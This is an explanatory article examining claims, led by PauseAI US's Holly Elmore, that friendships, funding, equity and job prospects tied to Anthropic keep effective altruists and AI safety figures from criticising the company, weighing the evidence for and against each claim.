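# Claims that social and financial ties to Anthropic mute criticism within AI safety

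## What ties connect Anthropic with effective altruism and AI safety?

Holly Elmore, who leads the advocacy group PauseAI US, and several other critics say that friendships, funding and job prospects tie much of the AI safety world to Anthropic. They argue that these ties keep people who fear advanced AI from publicly criticising a company that builds it.

Anthropic develops the Claude family of AI models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. Siblings Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now president, led the group. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former employees who say the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. It listed its shares in November 2026 and was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close of its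 first day of trading.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of its central organisations, defines it as a philosophy that combines "compassion and care with evidence and reason" (quoted in Shultz 2026, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*). Many of the movement's members came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers facing humanity. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, advocates and forum writers whose main concern is catastrophic risk from AI. The two groups overlap heavily, but some AI safety researchers want nothing to do with EA, and many effective altruists spend their careers on malaria or farm animals. Most of the argument about Anthropic takes place on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum, which the Centre for Effective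 Altruism runs. On both sites, readers' votes give each post and comment a score called karma.

Williams (2026) made a charge similar to Elmore's on the day of the share listing, arguing in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to lead the opposition to them. The best-known list of the ties comes from a dispute the year before. In an article in *Wired*, Daniela Amodei said of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology", and called it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that effective altruists did work at Anthropic but that EA was "not a theme of the organization or anything". On 30 March 2025 a pseudonymous user of the EA Forum, burner2 (2025), responded with the list in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*. Company documents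 and press reports support most of it, but a few items were weaker than they looked, and several are no longer current.

### Founders and staff

Giving What We Can is a public pledge to donate part of one's income, usually a tenth, to effective charities. According to burner2, Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign it and Askell the 67th, and Amodei also wrote a guest post for the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that helped give rise to effective altruism. This was all more than a decade ago, and having signed the pledge then is weak evidence of what someone believes now.

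Amodei's dealings with AI safety people are better documented. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. Amodei did not work in technology at the time. By July 2017 he was on OpenAI's safety team, whose only other member at the time was Paul Christiano. Amodei described that work on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that grew out of EA and advises people on careers that do good.

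Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. One employee, commenting under burner2's post as RavenclawPrefect, said they identify as an effective altruist and know many colleagues who do. They called the company "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though far less so than an actual EA organisation. Neither account includes figures, and a company of 5,000 is unlikely to have kept the mix it had as a start-up.

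Holden Karnofsky's career connects Anthropic with effective altruism and AI safety more closely than anyone else's. He co-founded GiveWell, and then co-founded Open Philanthropy with Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a large funder of AI safety work. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic's technical staff to work on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. Anthropic did not announce the hire, which Mathews and Goldman (2025) first reported a month later in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and once shared a house with Dario Amodei.

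Well before he took the job, Karnofsky stated publicly that his wife was Anthropic's president and co-founder, that she held significant equity in the company as well as equity in OpenAI, and that she had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding. He declined to give the amount. He said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict of interest. He also apologised for seeming to dismiss it and said he had not meant that it left his views unaffected. At that stage he thought he might have to limit himself to unofficial advice on safety standards, or avoid the subject. He later went to work on Anthropic's standards as an employee.

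The share listing has since made public that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. The co-founders have promised to give away most of this wealth.

Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and later led a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining the company to help design Claude's character. He showed the announcement to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, but stressed that he spoke only for himself.

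### Early money

Anthropic's first investors included some of the biggest donors to AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on AI risk, led the company's $124 million Series A in May 2021, its first large sale of shares to outsiders. Moskovitz also invested in that round. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of EA's largest funders, led the $580 million Series B in April 2022. Mathews and Goldman report that FTX invested $500 million of that total.

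burner2 put all three men down as early investors, which is right but loose. Tallinn has pointed out, in reply to a similar list, that Bankman-Fried's company came in after the first round and bought shares without votes.

Tallinn, though afraid of AI, says his policy is roughly to invest in it and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He believes that Anthropic would have raised the money without him, perhaps on better terms, and that its founders preferred him because they did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. He concedes that being able to point to sympathetic investors may have helped the company recruit. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, turned down a chance to invest to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans and becoming biased in the company's favour in thought and speech.

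FTX no longer has a stake in Anthropic. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, and in 2024 its administrators sold the shares for at least $884 million to repay customers. The other early backers now account for almost none of the capital Anthropic has raised. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at $141 billion, and the first two rounds together make up about half of one per cent of that. Those early investments matter now because of what the shares are worth to the people who hold them and to the causes those people fund.

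### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's governance is another tie. In 2023 the company gave five trustees the power to choose part of its board, so that some directors would answer to people other than investors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees control a special class of stock that lets them elect a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) counted four of the seven board seats as the Trust's in October 2026, which is a majority, though one of the four was vacant. Anthropic noted when it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment that trustees own no equity and are paid only for their time and service.

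| Date | Trustees |
|---|---|
| Founding, 2023 | Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Paul Christiano, Zach Robinson |
| March 2025 | Bahl, Shah, Robinson |
| July 2026 | Shah, Richard Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Bernanke |
| October 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke, Christopher Stubbs; one seat empty |

When burner2 wrote, every sitting trustee had some link to EA. Shah was a former managing director of GiveWell, and Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had long supported. Robinson had by far the strongest link, as chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the organisation behind the EA Forum. For a time, he therefore helped to pick Anthropic's directors while the forum's users were arguing about the company. Christiano, one of the first trustees, came from AI safety. He had founded the Alignment Research Center and was a former colleague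 of Amodei.

Few of these ties remain. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms, so Shah is the only one of the three still serving. The newer trustees are a former chair of the Federal Reserve, an astrophysicist and the head of a national security think tank. Mowshowitz writes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The Trust's power is also limited. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for the share sale, a company belonging to the seven founders receives 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz reads the document as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trustees.

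Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Cuéllar's background is in law and public policy, so the move is not evidence about effective altruists, but it shows that someone appointed to check the company can later take a job there.

### Careers

Few people in AI safety own early shares or sit on a trust, but many might one day apply for a job at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours has helped send people there. In 2025 a critic on LessWrong complained that it still recommended the company to talented engineers even though Anthropic had turned from cautious research to commercial products. A reader replied that the roles it linked to all had at least some bearing on safety or alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their makers intend. The reader conceded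 that the wider job board included some jobs whose only plausible benefit came from making Anthropic stronger.

80,000 Hours has defended listings of this kind by arguing that a listing does not endorse the company, and that a safety role inside a leading AI company can do good even if the company's overall effect is in doubt. This position is coherent, and it also means that a main source of career advice for effective altruists treats Anthropic as a place where a conscientious person might well work. Ben West, a commenter under burner2's post, guessed that the people quoted in *Wired* would be sorry to see that advice reversed.

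### The argument over candour

burner2 did not object to the Amodeis' declining the EA label. The complaint was that it is dishonest to suggest the absence of strong ties, when the company could simply have said that EA principles motivate many of its staff. Evasion over something so easy to check, the post went on, gives a reason to trust Anthropic less when the stakes are higher.

West agreed in part, arguing that it is unfair to draw staff and funding from a common pool without admitting to having benefited, and that the pool will run out if everyone does this. RavenclawPrefect thought the quotations gave "a pretty misleading picture" on their own, but had some sympathy for anyone whose public remarks a journalist searches for the most damaging line. Lorenzo Buonanno defended the two women outright, arguing that people can say they don't identify with a community without denying that they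 were once involved in it, and that much of the evidence was over ten years old. Buonanno added that a grant from GiveWell does not make a charity's chief executive an effective altruist, though he later acknowledged that Evidence Action had relied on EA money more than he had realised. Others said that one interview is weak evidence for the pattern alleged in the title.

The objections about age and about Bahl are fair. Two other items on the list are also questionable as ties, because a company value about good outcomes "for humanity in the long run" and the hiring of a specialist in the welfare of AI models show shared ideas rather than relationships. The replies don't refute the main items, which are the early staff, the first investors, Karnofsky's position and, at that time, the Trust.

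### Tie, bias and silence

Three claims need separate evidence: that people have ties to Anthropic, that those ties bias their judgement, and that they withhold criticism. A tie doesn't necessarily bias anyone, and a biased person may still speak freely. In the thread under burner2's post, a commenter named Jason distinguished bias from self-censorship. Financial entanglement might bias effective altruists, leading them to go easy on Anthropic and hard on OpenAI. Separately, people might censor themselves because their funders have a stake in the company, "whether or not the funders would actually act in a conflicted manner". This could silence even someone whose judgement of Anthropic is unbiased. All three claims differ from the charge Alexander disputes, that AI companies' warnings of catastrophe are marketing, because that charge concerns the companies' own motives for speaking.

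## What does Holly Elmore claim, and how well does her evidence hold up?

Elmore, a former insider, makes all three claims about the most influential people in effective altruism (EA) and AI safety. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and says she was an EA leader for a decade. She did EA organising at Harvard and later worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose main client was Open Philanthropy. She left that job to campaign for a pause in AI development and founded PauseAI US, which wants an international treaty to halt frontier development until it is safe to proceed. At the end of 2025, the group had three staff and a projected yearly budget of $440,000.

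### The argument

In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a running thread of short posts on the EA Forum, Elmore (2022) wrote on 13 June 2025 that effective altruism had "a serious courage problem". She described the fear she saw in people who considered opposing AI companies or thought they might lose the "legitimacy" that came from associating with them. She added that working with these companies ought to hurt, and that people should be looking for excuses not to do it.

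By the end of that year she had given up on the movement. In a farewell post on the forum, she called herself a hypocrite for telling people they could not change AI companies from within while she was still trying to change EA from within. She came back in late 2025 to raise money, and told readers that trying to convince them was no longer worth her time. Mordechai Rorvig interviewed her for *FOOM Magazine* in November and December. She made her fullest case to Liron Shapira around June 2026, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates. Shapira belongs to PauseAI US and shares many of her views, but he challenged her several times.

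Elmore's argument starts with friendship and status. She says that Anthropic's staff and the people who worry about AI belong to the same social circle, where Anthropic has the most power and the most opportunities to offer. In her view, people go easy on the company because they want to stay close to it, and they don't like to admit this.

Funders then influence which work people can make a living from. According to Elmore, Open Philanthropy's big AI safety programmes all funded technical research, and it would not consider funding campaigns for a pause. Technical researchers need access to advanced models, so they either work for the companies that own the models or need those companies' permission to study them.

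People who have taken such jobs, or hope to, then help one another find reasons why this is right. The usual reason, which Elmore calls "the Anthropic defense", is that a person had to help build dangerous AI because otherwise events would have gone worse. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so anyone can use this defence.

Most of this could happen without anyone at Anthropic asking for silence, which makes it more believable than a deliberate effort to silence critics, but harder to test. The best support came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who replied to the June post four days later. He agreed with the gist and said he had struggled with courage, especially while at OpenAI. He wrote that peer pressure, money and status have strong effects, "including on people who think they are unaffected". His testimony is first-hand and doesn't flatter him. But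 he worked at a different company, so it doesn't show whether people outside Anthropic hold back from criticising Anthropic.

Esben Kran, a technical researcher who works with the labs when he thinks it improves safety, also agreed. He said that the policy professionals he meets are "infinitely scared" to mention extinction risk or a pause, and he invited insiders to correct him. He thought this was because people hide their opinions on the way to power, and said that by the time they get there nobody will listen. That kind of ambition would keep people quiet about extinction risk even if they had no connection with Anthropic.

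### Open Philanthropy's refusal

Elmore's most important first-hand evidence concerns Open Philanthropy. She knew how to propose a new cause to Open Philanthropy's staff from her time at Rethink Priorities, and had done so on other people's behalf. She told Shapira that when she raised the idea of a pause in 2023, the staff were "very cagey" and gave her "nonsensical answers". This puzzled her, because Open Philanthropy paid for brief studies of many obscure causes. Her account is good evidence that the staff put her off, but she didn't tell Shapira what their answers were, so nobody else can judge whether they were nonsensical.

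Her explanation of such refusals has also become more serious over time. In June 2025 she complained that influential people had denied her grant applications because they disliked protests. By the end of the year she was saying that Open Philanthropy had lied to her because it served Anthropic's interests. Both could be true, but the later charge needs much more evidence. She points to the ties themselves, the funder's preference for technical work, and one piece of hearsay that Open Philanthropy privately calls Anthropic "our player". She doesn't identify the speaker or the occasion. Even if someone did use the phrase, it might only mean that they hoped Anthropic would do better than OpenAI, not that the funder had decided to shield the company from campaigners.

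Open Philanthropy's general statements about its grants suggest other reasons, though they don't discuss her proposal. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) says that Open Philanthropy is often unsure whether achieving a policy goal would be good or bad for society in the long run, and that it often declines to prioritise a goal because of this "sign uncertainty". A pause could easily be such a goal, since some people who fear AI think an early one would do harm.

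Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* in late 2024 that most guesses he had seen about why the organisation turned people down were wrong. He said its AI money had gone mostly into developing talent and basic research, and less into advocacy for specific interventions. This confirms part of Elmore's description but gives a different reason for it. In a later post, speaking for himself, Muehlhauser called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and encouraged people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to say so loudly. But he thought public argument was a small part of the work, and credited most concrete progress to people who had spent years "toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes".

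None of this rules out a conflict of interest. In 2023 Karnofsky was already married to Anthropic's president, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of the grants, still held his Anthropic shares. Forbes reported in November 2025 that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle early that year. Tuna said this was partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". She also compared AI with nuclear power. She thought early accidents had led the United States to regulate nuclear power almost out of existence, and that more thoughtful rules could have prevented the accidents and left room for innovation. A donor with this view might prefer regulation to a pause even if they owned no Anthropic shares.

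Elmore's own funding also counts against the simplest version of her charge. She has told forum users that PauseAI US receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly gives away the wealth of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round. Money from an early Anthropic investor can evidently still reach the company's critics.

### Figures that can be checked

Elmore told Shapira that Moskovitz gave "either five hundred or seven hundred million dollars" to start Anthropic. This is wrong. Anthropic (2021) listed him as one of several investors in its first round, which raised $124 million in total, less than a quarter of her lower figure. Anthropic did not name him when it announced the second round.

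She was speaking from memory and may have been thinking of FTX's $500 million, or of the $704 million that the first two rounds raised together. Forbes also gives a $500 million estimate for Moskovitz and Tuna's stake, but that is the shares' value years later. She greatly overstated Moskovitz's part in founding the company, but not how much he later stood to gain.

In the same answer she suggested that Open Philanthropy had at first been "invested" in OpenAI too. Forbes reports that the couple's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, and that neither the couple nor the foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

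Her pledge numbers are also doubtful. She says that Dario Amodei was the 63rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and thinks that Amanda Askell was the 64th, whereas burner2 put them at 43rd and 67th. Her argument depends only on both having signed early, which is true on either account. She describes Karnofsky's career and marriage correctly.

A far more important factual claim of hers is that the people whom Open Philanthropy's programmes draw into technical safety work go "almost entirely into industry". Her account of how funding leads to capture depends on this, but she gives no count. Anyone with a list of past grantees could check it by looking up where they work now.

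### "Sellout" and the reading of motives

When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic in November 2025, Elmore responded "Sellout" on Twitter and called his post "grade A cope". She later shared Rorvig's account of reading her response. Rorvig had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith, whose reasoning seemed anguished, but Elmore's response made Rorvig wonder whether he had been too forgiving.

She explained the remark to Shapira. In her view, Carlsmith, a moral philosopher, set out at length why he should not take the job and then took it. She was angry that people congratulated him, as though listing the objections had answered them. She thinks he took the job because making Claude was the most exciting work available and he would not be punished for it.

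Readers of Carlsmith's announcement can judge whether he answered his own objections, but Elmore's claim about his excitement is a guess. One reader of her newsletter thought that joining was probably a bad decision, though he or she was not fully confident, and did not rely on any theory of Carlsmith's motives. The announcement is also not an example of silence, since Carlsmith wrote in it that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a significant probability of "destroying the entire future of the human species". Elmore objects that he joined despite saying this.

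Her complaint about Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter covers new AI models in detail, bears more directly on whether ties to Anthropic mute criticism. She compares him to a bank regulator who has his office in the bank and all his friends there. She recalls asking him when he would write about Anthropic dropping the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and says he replied, "When they have a minute to breathe." If she remembers this correctly, he delayed a criticism out of consideration for the company. But she also agreed when Shapira asked whether Mowshowitz's coverage was consistently positive about Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with his later judgement that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust does not look like an AI safety body.

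Shapira mainly objected to Elmore's confidence about what other people are thinking. She had said, for example, that Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had recently joined OpenAI, would rather have gone to Anthropic. Shapira told her that she couldn't know this. Elmore replied that she was willing to speculate, because AI companies depend on getting the benefit of the doubt, and a rule against discussing motives protects people from scrutiny. Shapira answered that people who behave alike can have very different motives, and that anyone who guesses at them in public should clearly say they are guessing. Shapira's argument is stronger, because although motives do matter to whether someone is biased, Elmore's impression of a person's motives doesn't prove what they are.

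He then asked about himself. He uses Anthropic's coding tool, praises it on his show and invests in AI stocks, yet Elmore had never attacked him for any of this. She pointed out that he doesn't cover new models in detail or hype them, but said investing in AI was "playing with fire". When he asked whether she was sparing him because they had known each other for years, she admitted it was possible. Her admission is better evidence that friendship softens criticism than anything she said about other people's motives.

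### Is the dispute really about strategy?

Many of her critics say that people reject a pause because they think it is a bad idea. Under the June post, forum user Denkenberger guessed that most effective altruists would oppose a pause because they thought it would increase the overall risk, but would not support the companies' race either. Denkenberger gave AI risk researcher Carl Shulman as an example. Elmore replied that Shulman had written to her that he meant pauses by one side alone, which PauseAI does not advocate.

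Denkenberger then quoted Shulman as saying that a pause would achieve more later, that an early voluntary one might use up the opportunity, and that he might feel differently about a binding agreement among the great powers. So Elmore was right that Shulman had not rejected the treaty she wants. He had also given a reason, unrelated to Anthropic's interests, for not campaigning for a pause yet.

A commenter on Elmore's fundraising post wrote that people disagree about how well a pause movement would work, how much useful safety work is possible inside the companies, and probably how likely a catastrophe is. The commenter considered such disagreement unsurprising among reasonable people, given how uncertain these questions are. Elmore thought this explanation was too shallow. She replied that most effective altruists take it for granted that safety work means staying on good terms with the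 labs, and that their objections to a pause mostly stem from a fear of losing reputation and access. The commenter denied assuming this and asked for figures on what PauseAI had achieved and at what cost.

Neither of them could win the argument this way, because both explanations can be true. Someone can sincerely believe that safety researchers do a lot of good inside Anthropic and also find that belief convenient. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the views of people who hope for a job or a grant with those of equally informed people who don't.

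Muehlhauser thinks that superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He says he uses milder language than Yudkowsky mainly because he doubts that anyone can be so confident about poorly understood technologies, and less because of social pressure. His explanation is plausible, but Kokotajlo's warning about people who think they are unaffected applies to it.

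### Generalisation and tone

Denkenberger also argued that Elmore should direct her disappointment at the minority of effective altruists who want to speed AI up, since most of the community does not. She replied that she meant influential people in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington, including those who work for Anthropic, sit on what she called its "fake board" or turn down her grant applications. This narrower claim is much easier to defend, but she doesn't always keep to it. Her farewell post told readers they should all be ashamed, and two donors to PauseAI objected, one of whom had given $30,000. Under the fundraising post, she accused a commenter of threatening not to care about AI risk because she had made him uncomfortable. Someone who had worked with him replied that the commenter supported her strategy and had worked with a member of her own team on a project about lobbying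 Congress. She misjudged these people, although none of them was among the influential figures she says she has in mind.

Chris Leong, another forum user, agreed that many people lack courage, particularly in AI governance, but thought that shouting at them without a clear and realistic plan would cause strife for very little gain. Elmore later argued to Shapira that polite questions only prompt people to recite prepared justifications, so her best chance is to make them uncomfortable. One forum user thought her antagonism was a good way to recruit people who had grown tired of EA's manners. Nobody on either side offered evidence about who had joined or left PauseAI US because of her approach.

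Elmore also says she mostly stopped commenting on the forum after moderators reprimanded her for being upset at readers she saw as part of the problem. This happened in the same week that the forum featured one of her posts. By that account, the moderators objected to how she treated other users, not to her criticism of Anthropic, but she took the reprimand to mean that she could not make her case there if it made people feel bad.

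## Do equity, future donations, jobs and friendships bias judgement?

Elmore called Carlsmith a sellout for joining Anthropic. A reader of Carlsmith's LessWrong announcement objected more narrowly to his financial stake. Anthropic pays its staff partly in equity, so if Carlsmith, who was about to help design Claude's character, ever concluded that further training or deployment was unsafe, he could lose a lot of money by saying so. The reader thought that anyone taking such a job should first make sure they wouldn't have that much money at stake.

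### Equity

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, and thought it could do harm even if a person's judgement stayed clear. A shareholder might see that Anthropic ought to drop out of the race and still not want it to. He added that a cash salary has some of the same effect, because people who want to keep it may avoid making trouble.

He decided to accept the equity for now, partly because he could give the money away. He also said openly that he wanted security, freedom in his later career, and the means to help his family and fund his own projects. He would own the shares only if he stayed long enough, and he might still give them up if his role or his view of the risks changed. Meanwhile, he planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares fall.

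Carlsmith was less sure what the rule should be for everyone. He argued that if only safety staff turned down equity, they would earn much less than the colleagues who make the models more powerful, and safety jobs would lose applicants who care about money as well as risk. That is a good reason not to rely on individual sacrifice, but it doesn't count against Anthropic paying safety staff the same total in cash, an option he also mentions.

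Another Anthropic employee said their equity hardly affected their decisions. They could not remember ever thinking about their shares when they argued inside the company for something commercially costly. A reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them, so not noticing a motive is poor evidence that it is absent. The employee accepted this and agreed that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it. They then listed pressures they thought did bias them: their social environment, a stable high-status job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of being in the know. They thought the equity contributed "a tiny tiny fraction" compared with these.

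The reader's point also applies to that ranking, because someone who can't observe how money affects their thinking can't compare that effect with the effect of friends. The employee's admission deserves more weight than the denial, because it was less comfortable to make. Another reader concluded that if colleagues' beliefs distort judgement more than shares do, staff should refuse the shares and also have an explicit plan for resisting their colleagues' influence. That reader thought pessimists about AI needed such a plan too.

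Equity may also affect how much others believe a warning. One participant suggested that colleagues might listen more readily to someone who stood to lose money alongside them. The same participant expected equity to make the public less receptive, since people outside the company often can't tell which statements serve Anthropic's interests and already suspect that talk of extinction is good for business.

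### Friends and investors

Elmore was referring to both kinds of reward when she wrote, in *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, of people on the AI industry's "money and glory payroll". Michael Dickens, a writer on the EA Forum who has also pressed Carlsmith about his move, thinks the non-financial rewards may matter more. He cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that friendship is often a bigger conflict of interest than money. Dickens was troubled by friendships between senior people at Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, and he saw Open Philanthropy's reluctance to fund anyone trying to stop AI companies as a sign that it could not be trusted on AI safety.

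Caplan's claim is plausible, and friendship is a harder problem than equity because an employee can't sell it or state its value, as they can with shares. But Dickens has only thin evidence that this friendship changed this funder's decisions. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed with Dickens that Open Philanthropy's grants had gone wrong but blamed much of it on other things, chiefly Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party and a fear of bad publicity, though he warned that he was speculating. He also thought that grantees ran a slight risk by criticising Anthropic, mainly if they said outright that the company was harmful or should stop, but that the funder's concern for its reputation did more damage elsewhere.

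Wei Dai declined to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval or become biased. Jaan Tallinn did invest, but says the question of signalling approval made him hesitate and that he discussed it with Yudkowsky at the time. His usual defence is that Anthropic would have found the money anyway, though he accepts as fair the objection that if every investor reasons this way, together they supply the money. Dai doesn't rely on that objection, because he doubts that people's choices are linked closely enough for one investor's refusal to mean that many others would refuse too.

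Tallinn argues in favour of investing that his giving grows with his wealth, and that the world needs it most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do well. He says he cannot see that the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest. These arguments address the consequences of investing, but not Dai's other worry, about an investor's own thought and speech.

### People who may want the money

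Far more people hope for a job at Anthropic or a grant from its shareholders than own its shares. Jason, the commenter who distinguished bias from self-censorship under burner2's post, argued that effective altruism as a movement has a conflict of interest because its members believe that allies hold vast wealth in one company and hope those allies will spend it on the movement's causes. He would not treat effective altruists as a credible source on cryptocurrency or on Asana, the software company Moskovitz co-founded, either. But AI risk, unlike those subjects, is something the movement exists to work on.

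Jason thinks outsiders who learn of the stake may reasonably discount effective altruists' proposals about AI until effective altruists show that it hasn't influenced them. This is hard to show in a technical field, and a rival such as OpenAI would have a strong incentive to keep raising the issue. The stake would damage effective altruists' credibility even if it hadn't affected anyone's judgement.

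There are signs that the hopes are realistic. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that month, noted that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits best placed to review the company. The revised policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, expects little of this money to go to groups that want AI development halted, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

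An essay on the EA Forum in 2026 linked these worries in a causal chain. Effective altruism ranked AI safety as a top cause, which drew its members into AI companies. Some of the companies became enormously valuable and made those members rich. Their money now flows back through the movement's advisers and funds, and some of it reaches the organisations that are supposed to oversee the companies. The essay called this Moloch, Scott Alexander's name for situations in which everyone's sensible choices produce a result nobody wanted, though its author conceded that regulatory capture was a closer description.

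The author thought the weakest step in the argument was inferring capture from funding by many separate donors, since a community that funds what it believes in is not necessarily corrupt. The author answered that capture begins once funding weakens an organisation's ability to publish findings that threaten its donors, whether or not it currently has any. By this definition, a captured evaluator and an independent one could publish identical reports for years, so some observable test is needed to tell them apart.

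The essay also named several things that could break the chain. Governments in Britain, the United States and the European Union were paying for more safety work, and foundations with no link to effective altruism had entered the field. Anthropic's thousands of employees might disagree about where to give. Coefficient Giving might have strong rules on conflicts of interest that the author did not know about. A commenter said Anthropic's hiring makes the problem worse, because the company hires people who already share its outlook, so donors may think alike even before their colleagues influence them.

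The author then made three predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic equity will make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety non-profits.
- Organisations that recommend binding limits on frontier AI will see their funding grow more slowly than the field's average.
- The budget of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models and reviews AI companies' risk reports, will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial government or other non-industry money.

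The author will admit to being wrong if more than half the funding comes from outside the industry and safety groups' findings lead to binding constraints on Anthropic. Setting thresholds is good, but these overlap. If Anthropic money supplied 45% of the total and the rest came from outside the industry, the first prediction would come true, but one of the two conditions for admitting error would also be met. Even if the prediction about binding limits came true, it wouldn't show whether donors were protecting their shares or sincerely thought such limits were a mistake.

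Williams wants humanists to replace effective altruists as leaders. Williams objects to the movement's closeness to AI companies, and also thinks it is too open to handing the future over to AI. The second objection is about the movement's ideas, and whether it is right doesn't depend on who provides the funding.

### How much money there might be

The essay gives no figure for current funding. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving made roughly $840 million in grants in 2025, with nearly $490 million going to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety. The $490 million includes some work on other risks and leaves out every other funder, but it is a usable baseline and not far from Habryka's earlier estimate that the whole field spent about $400 million a year. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* gives a much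 broader figure of $1.25 billion for 2025 spending on all causes by six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism.

Anthropic's seven co-founders own 12.6% of the company, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Their stake was worth $139 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, which implies that the whole company was worth about $1.1 trillion. The better-known figure of $1.5 trillion probably includes shares that employees can still acquire, so applying 12.6% to it would overstate the founders' wealth. Their pledge to give away 80% comes to about $112 billion, a figure that Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) also reports.

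How much the founders give to AI safety each year then depends on how fast they give their money away and how much of it they choose to spend on AI safety. American law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their assets a year, which would be $5.6 billion here. But David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give modestly at first, so the founders may start slowly. The table compares a 5% rate with a 1% rate and assumes that all other AI safety funding stays at $490 million.

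| Pledge paid out each year | Share spent on AI safety | AI safety money per year | Founders' part of all AI safety funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% ($1.12 billion) | 5% | $56 million | 10% |
| 1% ($1.12 billion) | 10% | $112 million | 19% |
| 1% ($1.12 billion) | 25% | $280 million | 36% |
| 5% ($5.6 billion) | 5% | $280 million | 36% |
| 5% ($5.6 billion) | 10% | $560 million | 53% |
| 5% ($5.6 billion) | 25% | $1.4 billion | 74% |

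At the faster rate, the founders alone would pass the essay's 40% threshold if they spent about 6% of their giving on AI safety. At the slower rate, they would need to spend about 29%. The prediction is therefore quite likely to come true if the founders keep their word and the shares hold their value.

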